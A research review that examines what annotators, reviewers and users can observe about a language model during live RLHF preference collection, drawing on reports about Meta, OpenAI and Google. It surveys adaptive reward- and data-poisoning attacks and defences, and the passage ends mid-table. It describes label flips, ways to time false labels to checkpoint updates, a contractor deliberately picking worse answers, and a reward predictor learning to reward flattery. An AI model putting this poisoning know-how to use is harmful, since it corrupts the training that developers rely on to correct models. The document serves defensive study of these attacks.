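# What an attacker can see while human preferences are being collected to train a language model

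## How preferences are collected from a model that keeps changing

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Neither step teaches the model which of two passable answers people prefer, so a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains it on people's judgements of its answers. Most of those judgements are comparisons, because raters find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to score one accurately (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, *RLHF Workflow*, 2024).

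Researchers call the language model in training the *policy*, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. A *checkpoint* is one saved version of the policy, and a *preference pair* is two answers to the same prompt with a label saying which is better. Training on these pairs changes the policy's answers, and developers often then collect ratings on the new ones. A *round* runs from sampling answers to releasing the next checkpoint, and a *live loop* is a series of rounds that each use the current policy's answers. A rater who wants to corrupt the result is therefore trying to influence a policy that keeps changing, and can see some of the changes. How much this helps the rater depends on what happens within a round.

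### One round at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which Meta published in March, gives an unusually full account of a live loop. It describes the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and built 15 versions between March 2024 and March 2025, 12 to 41 days apart. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

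Each round starts with prompts, each of which is a conversation so far. Live traffic produces far more prompts than Meta can use. The team filters the logs for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and then adjusts the mix so that at least a tenth of the sample is opening turns and no single character supplies more than 3% of the conversations. Outside data vendors, user-experience researchers and content specialists supply further prompts by chatting with the newest version of the model through an internal interface.

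The second answer in each comparison comes either from a pool of policies or from a model instructed to rewrite a reply, so a pair need not consist of two samples from the latest checkpoint. The team discards pairs whose answers differ too much in length or number of emoji, since a reward model could otherwise learn to score those features instead of quality. Annotators see the character's description and the conversation, and rank the two answers by how engaging they are. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. They work with both finished transcripts and chats they hold themselves.

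The rankings train a *reward model*, a second neural network that gives any answer a score. Meta uses the scores at two stages. In rejection sampling, a model writes several answers to a recent prompt, and the highest-scoring one becomes an example for ordinary fine-tuning if its score clears a threshold. Later, in reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

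Before release, each candidate goes through automated tests and a red-team review, in which testers try to provoke unsafe behaviour. Meta then runs an A/B test: a random group of users, typically 10% of traffic, gets the new model for seven days while another group keeps the old one. By the team's count, seven of the eight versions deployed after launch raised engagement. With the exception, version 12, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%, even though a reward model rated its answers above its predecessor's on 70.7% of user prompts. The policy had shifted towards answers that the reward model overrated, and the team has since tried to keep that win rate below 65%. Nobody had tampered with the version 12 data, but reinforcement learning can amplify a planted error in a reward model just as it amplifies an accidental one.

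### What one label does

Meta's reward models, like most, rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden quality score r and that the gap between two scores sets the odds of a rater's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the gap is 1 and raters should pick A about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these percentages.

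Training applies the formula in reverse, adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, a label in favour of A gives a penalty of 0.31, while a label in favour of B gives a penalty of 1.31 and changes the scores more. The reward model's purpose is to score answers that nobody has rated, which it does by generalising from the labelled pairs, so a false label can affect more than its own pair. During reinforcement learning, a second penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, where the scores are most reliable.

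Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the need for a separate reward model. They showed that if a policy maximises a reward under that second penalty, the reward equals β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability under a frozen reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The prompt term cancels when the rewards for two answers to the same prompt are subtracted, so the Bradley-Terry loss can train the policy directly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a label therefore raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, more or less strongly depending on how the policy currently ranks the two.

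Both methods need pairs, but most feedback from ordinary users does not come in pairs. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) devised a method for single labels, with a loss modelled on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people perceive gains and losses. Each answer carries one mark, desirable or undesirable, so one click from one user on one answer is a complete training example. In the notation of *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), the method computes r = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and compares it with a reference point z₀. A desirable answer contributes λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) to the total that training maximises, and an undesirable one contributes λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)). The two λ weights let a developer weight desirable and undesirable answers differently. A thumbs-up makes the answer more probable than it was under the reference model,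 and a thumbs-down makes it less probable. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and could still match DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples.

### A fixed dataset and a live loop

None of these methods requires repeated rounds of collection and training. A developer can collect all the preference pairs beforehand, often using answers from other companies' models, and train once. Dong and colleagues call this the offline setting, in which nobody can ask the raters anything more once training starts. Someone who poisons such a dataset has to choose every false label before training begins, so they can't use what they learn from that run to adjust the labels.

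Developers have a practical reason to prefer fresh ratings because old ones stop fitting the model as it changes. Dong and colleagues cite early Anthropic work in which the policy's answers became, during training, on average more than e^25 (roughly 70 billion) times as probable as they had been under the starting model. Raters who had compared only the starting model's answers would have seen almost nothing like them. At Meta, ratings became outdated within weeks. A reward model trained on data up to 23 September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of transcript pairs from that batch, but on only 57.2% from the batch of 18 October. On the October pairs from annotators' own chats, it agreed on 50.3%, which is about chance. Fresh prompts also helped. Nie and colleagues trained the same checkpoint separately on prompts from the latest model's traffic and on prompts from earlier versions' traffic,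 and the newer prompts gave 10.6% more engagement depth.

The remedy is *on-policy data*, meaning answers written by the same checkpoint that is about to be trained on them. Practitioners use the term loosely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies it to data from the current family of models. Even in this loose sense, the people who rate the answers regularly see the model under development. This exposure is hard to remove, since their ratings are useful because the answers come from that model.

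The practice goes back at least to 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic retrained its models roughly once a week for about five weeks and gave each new batch to its crowdworkers, often several versions at once. In a controlled comparison with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred the model whose training data included answers from the newer versions. Meta did much the same a year later. *Llama 2* (2023) reports weekly batches of annotation, more than 1.4 million comparisons and five successive RLHF versions. It gives the same reason, that a reward model quickly loses accuracy on answers unlike those it was trained on.

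A bad label may also affect later rounds of training. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with small models, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked best. Starting each round from the original fine-tuned model was robust, whereas runs that built on the previous round's policy often failed to recover from early mistakes. The labels were honest, but if the results carry over to dishonest ones, pooling would keep a false label in every later training set, and building on the previous policy could preserve its effects even after someone had deleted the label.

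### Who supplies the ratings

An *annotator* is a person, usually a contractor, paid to rate or compare answers. Lambert describes a smaller contract with a data vendor, worth about $500,000, as six weeks of weekly deliveries. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors improving its models and that several lost their jobs for having AI do the work. These cases involved shortcuts, not sabotage, but they show that a label filed under an annotator's name may not be that person's judgement.

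*Reviewers* check what annotators produce. Little has been published about them, and the most useful accounts are old. At Anthropic in 2022, the researchers did the checking themselves. About 20 crowdworkers supplied some 80% of the early data, an average of 4% each. The researchers judged them by the quality of their writing in the chats, expecting good writers to be good judges too, and did not filter them by their labels. When the researchers later compared the workers' labels with their own, the labels matched only about 63% of the time. With that much disagreement, a deliberate *label flip*, which marks the worse of two answers as the better one, would have looked much like an ordinary difference of opinion.

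Second opinions cost money, and in Meta's test, using them to select unanimous pairs did not improve the reward model's accuracy. Nie and colleagues had three annotators label the same pairs. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair reached 70.96% accuracy on a test set where all three had agreed, and one trained only on unanimous pairs reached 70.86%. Honest disagreement seems to average out in training. Coordinated false labels all bias the model in the same direction, so the result doesn't show that skipping second opinions is safe when annotators may be attackers.

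*Company staff* choose the prompts, the checkpoints and when to retrain, so they know these details directly, while everyone else has to guess them. *Deployment users* are ordinary users whose ratings, behaviour or words may end up in training. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked internal documents that people read real ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models.

Users give some feedback explicitly, through a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers or a written comment, and a company infers the rest from their behaviour. Meta, for instance, trained one small model to predict whether a user would continue chatting within ten minutes of a reply, and others to predict emoji reactions and written feedback. These were poor guides. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so the predictor learned to reward flattery.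 They seldom gave one to a clarifying question, so it also favoured long answers over questions. Meta used only two of the signals, continuing and thumbs-up, and only as extra scores when ranking candidates for rejection sampling. The annotators' comparisons remained the main reward. In this pipeline an annotator therefore influences the policy more directly than a user does, although users still supply many of the prompts and their behaviour in the A/B test is used to help judge each new version.

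### Terms for attacks

*Poisoning* means supplying false training data or labels to change what a model learns. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chatbot that learns from users' moods. The chatbot compliments a hostile user, who pretends to be angry, and the system records the compliment as a mistake.

A *non-adaptive* attack follows a rule fixed in advance, while an *adaptive* attack changes in response to what the attacker learns about the policy during training. A *white-box* attacker has access to the model's internals, such as its weights and probabilities, and a *black-box* attacker does not. Zhang and colleagues analyse an adaptive, white-box attacker who can read everything the learner has stored at every step. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies the opposite case, in which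 the attacker starts out knowing neither the learner's algorithm nor its environment.

Annotators and users fall between those two. They have no access to the weights, but they may have some *policy information*, meaning anything an attacker knows about the model in training: its answers, identity, internals, update times or response to labels. An attack can be adaptive without being white-box, since an annotator can read a new checkpoint's answers and change how they label in response. No published study appears to have tested an adaptive attacker in a live training loop, so the evidence on how much this information helps an attacker comes from related experiments, theory and reporting.

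## What annotators, reviewers and users can and cannot see

What a rater can learn about a policy depends first on what the rater's screen shows. Companies rarely publish those screens, and contractors have reason to keep quiet about them. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, based on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews, describes restrictive nondisclosure agreements and complicated chains of contractors between the workers and the technology companies. The fullest public accounts are Meta's paper on its AI characters and two September 2026 reports by the news site 404 Media, which obtained internal documents about OpenAI's contractors. Shorter news stories add a few facts about Google and other Meta projects.

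### An annotator at OpenAI

OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's answers, under the internal name Project Lily. They are called "prompt reviewers", though their work is annotation. According to Cox, who wrote both 404 Media reports, a contractor picks a task from a dashboard and only then sees the user's prompt, which can be a whole conversation. The contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several ChatGPT answers to the prompt. Contractors therefore have some choice of task but no control over the prompt.

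The dashboard leaves out the username. OpenAI also runs the conversations through a model called Privacy Filter, which removes personal information but misses some of it. A "user memories summary" sometimes appears above the prompt, outlining what the person has used ChatGPT for and occasionally mentioning where they live. Cox treats this as a privacy problem, but it may also matter for poisoning. If ChatGPT had the same summary when it wrote the answers, the contractor can see some of the context behind them and is less likely to mistake a reply tailored to one person for the policy's general behavior.

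Contractors also get instruction guides. Before any new checkpoint appears, anyone who has read them knows how OpenAI wants to change the policy, including which habits it wants to make rarer. Under one guide, replies should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) lists the faults that contractors look for, including "AI-speak", condescension, emojis and sycophancy. For example, ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but it must not write "as a chef, I like to". Contractors flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise check accuracy.

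They know less about how common those habits are now, because a guide describes the target behavior, and the current model may be far from it. Rule changes are not a reliable clue either. Tech Times UK reports that one contractor complained that the rules constantly shift and often clash. When rules change that often, a new one does not necessarily mean that the model has developed a new fault.

### An annotator at Meta

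Nie and colleagues describe a simpler annotation screen, which shows the character's name, traits and instructions, the conversation so far, and the latest answer or answers, sometimes with set questions about their quality.

Meta calls the task static when annotators rate finished transcripts and interactive when they rate chats they hold themselves. An attacker would value the interactive task more, because the annotator chooses what the model responds to, as a user does, and also ranks the answers. In one variant, annotators mildly provoke the model to test whether it keeps to its character's traits and instructions, which are highlighted on the screen. They tag any answer that does not, and write a replacement if both answers fail.

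Nothing in this description suggests that annotators are told which model wrote which answer. The current policy may not have written both, so an annotator who prefers one answer can't tell whether that choice favors the current policy.

Annotators cannot easily tell whether their ranking will train a reward model or help decide if a candidate model is good enough to release. Before a public release, Meta has people compare the new version with the previous one, using a procedure that mirrors the ordinary interactive task. The only stated difference is that a random draw, not the annotator's preference, decides which model's answer continues the conversation.

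The comparison does show one annotator two successive versions of the model, but the versions were close in quality. Before the July 2024 launch, annotators preferred the newer version between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. An annotator who assumed that the better answer came from the newer model would have been right only slightly more than half the time. Differences in style might identify the newer model more reliably, but the win rates don't measure that.

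The questions on the form can be informative, because Nie and colleagues changed them in response to feedback from live traffic, new features and failures that needed a fix. The team also adjusted the annotation guidelines after version 12 used too many emojis, but otherwise tried to keep them stable so that labels from different months would be consistent. A change in the guidelines at Meta was therefore probably better evidence of a fault in the deployed model than a change at OpenAI, where the guidelines seem to change constantly.

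### Client, model and version

Contractors often know which company they are working for. Smith (2025) relays interviews with four contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots through the platforms Alignerr and Outlier. They said that personal data appeared unredacted more often in Meta's projects than in similar projects for other clients, which they could tell only if they knew which client each project was for. Contractors on Project Lily also know that they are rating ChatGPT.

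Some projects have codenames, which may or may not hide the client. Business Insider reported on a Meta project called Musen at Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to AI developers. The contractors' tasks included ranking models against each other. One contractor recalled being told repeatedly how happy "the client" was, so it is unclear whether everyone on the project knew the client's name.

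Annotators who know the client may still not know which model wrote an answer, particularly when a company mixes in answers from its competitors. The text of an answer can identify the model even without help from the interface. In 2024, Google gave contractors up to 30 minutes per prompt to decide whether Gemini or Claude, Anthropic's model, had answered better. According to Techzine, the contractors began to notice references to Claude on Google's internal platform, and the text of at least one answer explicitly identified Claude as its author.

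None of these accounts shows a company telling contractors which checkpoint they are rating. Meta comes closest to revealing it, because its data vendors chat with each new version and their workers could reasonably guess that they are seeing the newest one. The workers would still not know its version number, what had changed since the previous version, or whether both answers in a pair came from it.

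A pause in tasks gives contractors only weak evidence of when a model was updated. Work may stop while a company retrains the model, but it also stops for other reasons. The Musen project often paused and restarted to accommodate contractors in different time zones. In the Communications Workers of America survey, which covered many kinds of data work, 66% of workers said they spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks.

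### People who check other people's work

OpenAI's suppliers employ a second layer of contractors to review the work of the first. The second report by Cox quotes an internal document for these reviewers, which calls the people they check "evaluators" and covers the feedback and comments that reviewers write. Reviewers look for signs that an evaluator used AI, such as repetitive words, certain punctuation habits and very fast completion, so they presumably see how long a task took as well as the resulting judgement.

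This lets reviewers see how other people label, which ordinary annotators may not be able to do. A project can include more than ten thousand contractors, and each reviewer sees only a small part of their work. But many reviewers also post examples in Slack channels and ask colleagues whether the work looks AI-generated. Reviewers could therefore form a reasonable idea of what typical labels look like and how unusual a particular label would be.

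Annotators sometimes get feedback on their work, although reviewers may not tell them what made them suspicious. Even good feedback doesn't mean that a label was used in training. At Meta, the team can leave labels out for reasons unrelated to the annotator's conduct. It holds back some labelled data to test reward models. For tasks in which characters generate images, it has several people label each item and keeps only the items on which they largely agree, so it can discard an honest label because the other annotators disagreed. A contractor who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst answers was unsure how much difference it made, with hundreds of other people also rating.

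### An ordinary user

Users write their own prompts and read the answers. They can also regenerate an answer to get another sample for the same prompt. Meta's characters accept thumbs-up, thumbs-down and "love" reactions as well as written comments. Chat products sometimes show two answers and ask which the user prefers, although Nie and colleagues do not include this choice among the signals they list. A user who is offered the choice sees a pair, as an annotator does, but the company decides when to offer it.

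Users know which product they are using, but often not which version. During one of Meta's A/B tests, two people chatting with the same character on the same day can get different policies, and nothing in Meta's account suggests that either would know.

Users also mostly cannot see whether their conversations enter training, though privacy settings give them some indication. OpenAI may use consumers' conversations to improve its models unless they opt out. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses human review for users who opt in, and that Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats. Users who decline can expect the company to leave their conversations out, while those who agree know only that theirs are eligible. Most conversations will never reach an annotator.

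### The inventory

In the table, D marks entries that a source documents, and I marks entries inferred from what the sources describe. "Unknown" means that no source establishes whether the person can see the item. "Later behaviour" means answers from checkpoints released after the person gave their labels, and "use of own label" means whether the person can find out that their label was used in training.

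| Participant | Control of prompt | Sight of a pair | Model identity | Update time | Later behaviour | Others' labels | Reward scores | Weights | Use of own label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI annotator, Project Lily | No (D) | Yes (D) | Product (D) | Unknown | Partly (I) | Unknown | No (I) | No (I) | Unknown |
| Meta annotator, static task | No (D) | Yes (D) | Product (I) | Unknown | Partly (I) | No (I) | No (I) | No (I) | Unknown |
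| Meta annotator, interactive task | Yes (D) | Yes (D) | Newest version (I) | Partly (I) | Partly (I) | No (I) | No (I) | No (I) | Unknown |
| OpenAI reviewer of annotators | No (I) | Yes (I) | Product (I) | Unknown | Partly (I) | Yes (D) | No (I) | No (I) | Unknown |
| Deployment user | Yes (D) | Sometimes (I) | Product (D) | Partly (I) | Yes (D) | No (I) | No (I) | No (I) | Unknown |
| Project Lily annotator who also uses ChatGPT | As user (I) | As annotator (D) | Product (D) | Partly (I) | Yes (I) | Unknown | No (I) | No (I) | Unknown |

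The annotators' entries for later behaviour are "partly" because annotators see new answers only in the tasks they are given. Those tasks may contain answers from an old checkpoint, a new one or another company's model. Users can return to the product at any time and ask the same thing again.

The columns for reward scores and weights are the most uniform, but the evidence for them is indirect, because every "no" is inferred from descriptions of the screens that don't mention these items. It would be odd for a company to show raters the reward model's score, since that could sway their judgement, but no source states that every company withholds it.

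### Seeing answers and knowing the policy

An annotator who reads two answers has seen at most two samples from the policy, and can infer very little from them about the probability of any particular answer.

Answers from Meta's characters averaged roughly 50 to 65 tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model produces one at a time. If the policy gives each token of a 60-token answer a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.5^60, or about one in 10^18, which is too small to estimate by counting how often the answer turns up. If the other answer on the screen also has 60 tokens, each with a probability of 0.45, the first answer is more than 500 times as probable as the second, yet the two may look equally ordinary to the person comparing them.

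In direct preference optimization, that hidden ratio affects how much a label changes the policy. The annotator can see which answer is better and guess which way a label would push the policy, but can't tell how far, because that depends on numbers that are not on the screen.

In Meta's case, outsiders can do part of that calculation, because the characters started from Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download. A capable attacker could compute the exact probability of an answer under the starting model. But that probability is a poor substitute for the one under the current policy, because the two can move very far apart during training.

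A large change in a model's general habits is much easier to detect than the probabilities of individual answers are to estimate. Meta's characters broke their instructions 26.6% of the time in version 2 and 5.8% of the time in version 8. By a standard calculation, someone with about 45 random answers from each version would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Consecutive versions are harder to tell apart. Version 3 broke instructions 22.6% of the time, and detecting its improvement over version 2 with the same reliability would take about 1,800 answers from each.

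Few annotators will collect 1,800 answers from a known version, and the answers they see are not a random sample, because Meta adjusts the mix of conversations. Annotators can share what they notice, as Google's contractors did when they remarked in an internal chat that Claude's answers seemed to put more emphasis on safety. Sharing helps most with striking differences like that one. It helps less with small shifts, because people tend to pass on impressions and examples without counting the answers that showed nothing unusual.

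Users have an advantage here because they can repeat the same prompt. Someone who regenerates an answer 20 times gets 20 samples of the policy's behaviour on that prompt, as long as the company doesn't switch the model in the meantime. But if a behaviour never appears in those 20 answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### One person as contractor and user

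Some Project Lily contractors almost certainly use ChatGPT at home too, given that there are hundreds of contractors and more than 900 million users, though Cox does not describe one. These contractors read the guides and rate answers to strangers' prompts at work, and at home they can choose their own prompts, repeat them, and check after an update whether the answers have changed.

The contractor follows the guide's rule that ChatGPT must not claim human experiences and marks down answers that do. At home, the contractor occasionally asks ChatGPT about cooking from a private account. If ChatGPT gradually stops writing as though it cooks, the contractor has learned that the policy is moving towards the company's aim, which neither the guide nor the private account would have shown alone.

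However, the contractor has learned almost nothing about the effect of their own labels. Every colleague with the same guide was pushing in the same direction, and OpenAI could have produced the change by other means, such as new instructions to the model. A contractor who rated against the guide would learn no more. If ChatGPT still improved, OpenAI might have discarded those labels, or the honest majority might have outweighed them, and the public model would look the same in either case.

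Anyone combining the views also needs some confidence that both show the same model. The answers at work might come from a checkpoint that OpenAI has not released or has already replaced. At Meta, an annotator with a private account has about a one in ten chance of getting the new version during the week of an A/B test, so about nine times out of ten they would be comparing the answers at work with those of an older model.

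The Project Lily contractor faces a further obstacle, because they control prompts at home but see sets of answers to rate only at work. OpenAI has so many other people's conversations to draw on that the contractor could not count on being given their own to rate. Meta's interactive annotators don't face this problem, because they write the conversation, see both answers and rank them within a single task. A private account would mainly let them see how the public version behaves later.

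## What theory says an attacker gains by watching the learner

Annotators and users get only brief, partial views of a policy as it changes. To find out how much a better view would help an attacker, researchers have studied programs that are far simpler than language models and learn by trial and error or from a stream of examples. These programs are small enough that a researcher can let one attacker see everything, restrict what another sees, and measure the difference. The evidence consists of proofs and simulations. None of it involves people comparing answers, which separate experiments have studied.

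### The formal distinction

The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues precisely defines adaptive and non-adaptive attacks. At step t, the learner in state s_t takes an action a_t, moves to state s_{t+1} and receives a reward r_t. The attacker adds a positive or negative amount δ_t to that reward, up to a limit Δ. In a non-adaptive attack, δ_t depends only on s_t, a_t and s_{t+1}, so the attacker always changes the reward for the same transition by the same amount. In an adaptive attack, δ_t can also depend on Q_t, the learner's table of values at step t.

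The table comes from Q-learning, a method that keeps one number for each pair of state and action. The number estimates the total reward that will follow from taking that action in that state, with later rewards counting for less. After each move, the program shifts the number for that state and action towards the reward it received plus the highest number in the next state. It usually takes the action with the highest number but sometimes picks one at random.

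The attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy in certain states. An attack is measured by the number of steps on which the table still favours a different action in at least one of those states, and a lower number is better for the attacker.

### Why steering the learner saves time

The paper's running example is a row of five states with a goal at the right-hand end. The learner starts beside the goal and returns to that starting state each time it reaches the goal. Every move carries a penalty of 0.1 and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the best policy is always to go right. The attacker wants the learner to go right everywhere except in the leftmost state, where it should go left and bump into the wall.

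The difficulty is that the learner hardly ever visits the leftmost state. In the experiments it chooses left or right at random on 10% of steps, so a learner that favours going right moves left on only 5% of all steps. By a standard calculation, it would take about 8,000 steps on average to reach the left end by chance. Each extra state in the row would make the wait about 19 times longer.

A fixed rule doesn't help much here. It could reward the learner for going left, but it would keep doing so forever, and the target policy requires the learner to go right in every state but one. An attacker who can see the table can reward left moves at first, teach the learner to bump into the wall once it reaches the left end, and only then start rewarding right moves elsewhere. The attacker corrects the states farthest from the start first. If it corrected the state next to the left end too early,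 the learner would turn back there and seldom reach the end.

Zhang and colleagues call this the Fast Adaptive Attack. Over 1,000 runs, it left the learner off target for an average of about 30 steps out of 100,000, compared with 9,430 for a fixed attack. The comparison favors the adaptive attack because it could change each reward by up to 1, while the fixed attack could change it by only 0.2.

Other tests set the same limit on how much both kinds of attack could change the rewards. With a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than non-adaptive ones. With a limit of 1, the best adaptive attack needed only 13 steps, while the best non-adaptive attacks improved only slightly and still needed many steps. Seeing the table helped only an attacker who could also change the rewards by a large amount.

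Some of the advantage may come from changing the rule partway through, which doesn't necessarily require seeing the learner. An attacker could decide in advance to reward left moves for a set number of steps and then switch. The paper's non-adaptive attacks exclude such schedules because each change to the reward depends only on the move, so its results don't separate the value of watching the learner from the value of a well-planned schedule.

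### How the advantage grows

For the general result, let |S| be the number of states, |A| the number of actions, k the number of states where the attacker wants a particular action, H the maximum length of an episode and ε the share of random picks. Let D be the longest expected journey between any two states when the learner heads for its destination as directly as its random picks allow. The expected cost of the Fast Adaptive Attack is then at most

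k|S||A|H/(1 − ε) + (|A|/(1 − ε)) × (|A|/ε)^k × D.

The bound holds only if Δ is large enough for the attacker to make every change the procedure requires. The number of target states, k, also has to be small because it is an exponent. With two actions and a 10% chance of picking an action at random, |A|/ε is 20, so each additional target state makes the second term 20 times larger. If k grows no faster than the logarithm of |S|, the whole bound is polynomial in |S| for grid-like environments where episode length grows at most in proportion to |S|.

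For the non-adaptive attack, the corresponding upper bound is exponential in |S|. This alone doesn't show that the attack is slow, since the attack could finish much sooner than the bound. But in the row of states the attack is slow, because the wait for a chance visit to the far end grows exponentially.

Zhang and colleagues checked this on rows of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states, with a generous limit of 2 on each change. The cost of the best non-adaptive attack they found grew roughly exponentially with the length of the row, while the cost of both adaptive attacks grew linearly, which is better than the theory guarantees.

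An attacker with access to the table still needed a good plan. The researchers also let a general-purpose learning algorithm with the full view find its own attack. In four experiments, two on rows and two on a 10-by-10 grid with different sets of targets, it never achieved all the target actions. They suggest that it failed because it seldom came across the rarely visited states. When it started from the Fast Adaptive Attack instead, it succeeded, and on the harder set of grid targets it cut the time from about 1,000 steps to about 500.

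The rough counterpart of a rarely visited state in language models is a kind of answer that the policy almost never writes. Annotators can't reward an answer they never see. Someone who noticed related answers becoming more common might know when to change what they reward, but this is an analogy that the simulations don't test.

### When no attack works

If the attacker can change each reward only slightly, watching the learner does not help in the long run. In the example, a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its value, so changing every reward by Δ can shift an entry in the table by at most Δ/(1 − 0.9), or 10Δ, once learning has settled. At best, the attacker can raise the value of the target action by 10Δ and lower the value of the correct one by 10Δ, which closes a gap of 20Δ.

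In the leftmost state, going right is worth about 0.385 and going left about 0.247. The gap is 0.139, and dividing it by 20 gives a threshold of 0.0069. Below this threshold, the learner eventually goes right in every state. The proof covers any sequence of changes, including one chosen by an attacker who reads the table at every step.

In general there are two thresholds. Below Δ₁, which depends on the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state, the learner ends up with the correct policy. Below Δ₂, which depends on the largest gap the attacker has to overcome, the attacker can't keep the target policy in place, although the learner may still choose the wrong action in some states. In the example both thresholds are 0.0069, because the leftmost state determines both.

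The guarantees of success start much higher. The fixed attack is certain to work eventually above 0.132, and simulations indicate that the Fast Adaptive Attack is fully unconstrained at 1. These figures are cautious, since every attack the researchers tried at 0.1 also worked. They suggest designing rewards so that good actions score well above bad ones, a defence that doesn't depend on secrecy.

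### Knowing the future and caring only about the end

An attacker who watches the learner still doesn't know what data it will receive next. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) measured how much this matters by comparing two attackers. The *online* attacker sees the learner's current model and all the data so far, and can alter each new data point as it arrives. The *clairvoyant* attacker also knows every future data point.

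In one simulation, the learner had to find the centres of two clusters of numbers, at −1 and +1, while the attacker tried to push the learner's estimates out to −3 and +3. The attacker's score combined the distance from its goal with the amount of tampering, and lower was better. Over 500 steps, the score was 3,643 with no attack, 1,265 for the online attacker and 1,256 for the clairvoyant one. The online attacker achieved more than 99% of the clairvoyant attacker's reduction without knowing the future.

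Planning mattered much more. A greedy attacker, who saw the same model but minimised only the immediate cost, got no lower than 3,372. The successful attackers tampered heavily at first to move the model quickly, then needed only small changes to hold it in place. In seven of ten tests on real data, the online attacker could plan 80 steps ahead and matched the clairvoyant one. In the other three, computing time limited it to 20 steps and it did worse.

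Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the online attacker loses by having to estimate the distribution of the data. The limit halves each time the number of examples the attacker has collected quadruples. It is loose, because with the settings used in the experiments, it rules out the worst possible result only if the estimated distribution is within about 1% of the true one. The simulations are better evidence that foresight adds little, but the attacker could see the model in all of them.

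The attacker's aim also affects which information is useful. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, call an attack *semi-online* if the attacker cares only about the final model and *fully online* if the attacker cares about damage throughout training. Both kinds of attacker know all 400 training examples and their order in advance, and can alter a limited number of them.

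When the learner weighted every example equally, or reduced the weight of later ones slowly, the semi-online attacks concentrated on the end of the stream. The fully online attacks usually started near the beginning, where a change could harm more of the later models. When the learner reduced the weight quickly, the early examples dominated even the final model, and both kinds of attack concentrated on the start.

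Attacks that took the order into account did more damage than one that ignored it, except on a simple synthetic dataset. They also beat plain label flips, even though Wang and Chaudhuri tried flipping labels at the start, at the end and at random, and reported whichever worked best. An attacker who cares only about the final model would therefore benefit from knowing when training will end. A live loop may have no obvious final model, because people use each release while the company trains the next.

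### Watching past choices without seeing inside

The attackers described so far could all see inside the learner. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) compares two attackers who see only what the learner does. The main learner is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It bases each choice on a record of its earlier choices and rewards. Its weights stay fixed during the test, so the attacker can influence it only by corrupting the rewards in the record.

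Here an attacker is adaptive if it can use the learner's past interactions when altering a reward, and non-adaptive if it uses only the latest choice and its true reward. In the test, the learner chose 500 times among five options with different average payoffs, and the researchers measured *regret*, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option. They also tested Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each option according to the probability that it is the best.

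The table gives average regret with 95% margins. The attackers in the Thompson sampling rows trained against that method, and those in the other rows trained against the transformer.

| Learner | Share of rewards corrupted | Adaptive attacker | Non-adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 10% | 91.0 ± 29.3 | 27.4 ± 1.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 20% | 91.6 ± 35.0 | 51.8 ± 3.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 40% | 104.2 ± 26.7 | 94.3 ± 4.8 |
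| Transformer trained against non-adaptive attacks | 10% | 44.6 ± 17.7 | 14.1 ± 0.7 |
| Transformer trained against non-adaptive attacks | 20% | 54.7 ± 15.5 | 17.5 ± 0.9 |
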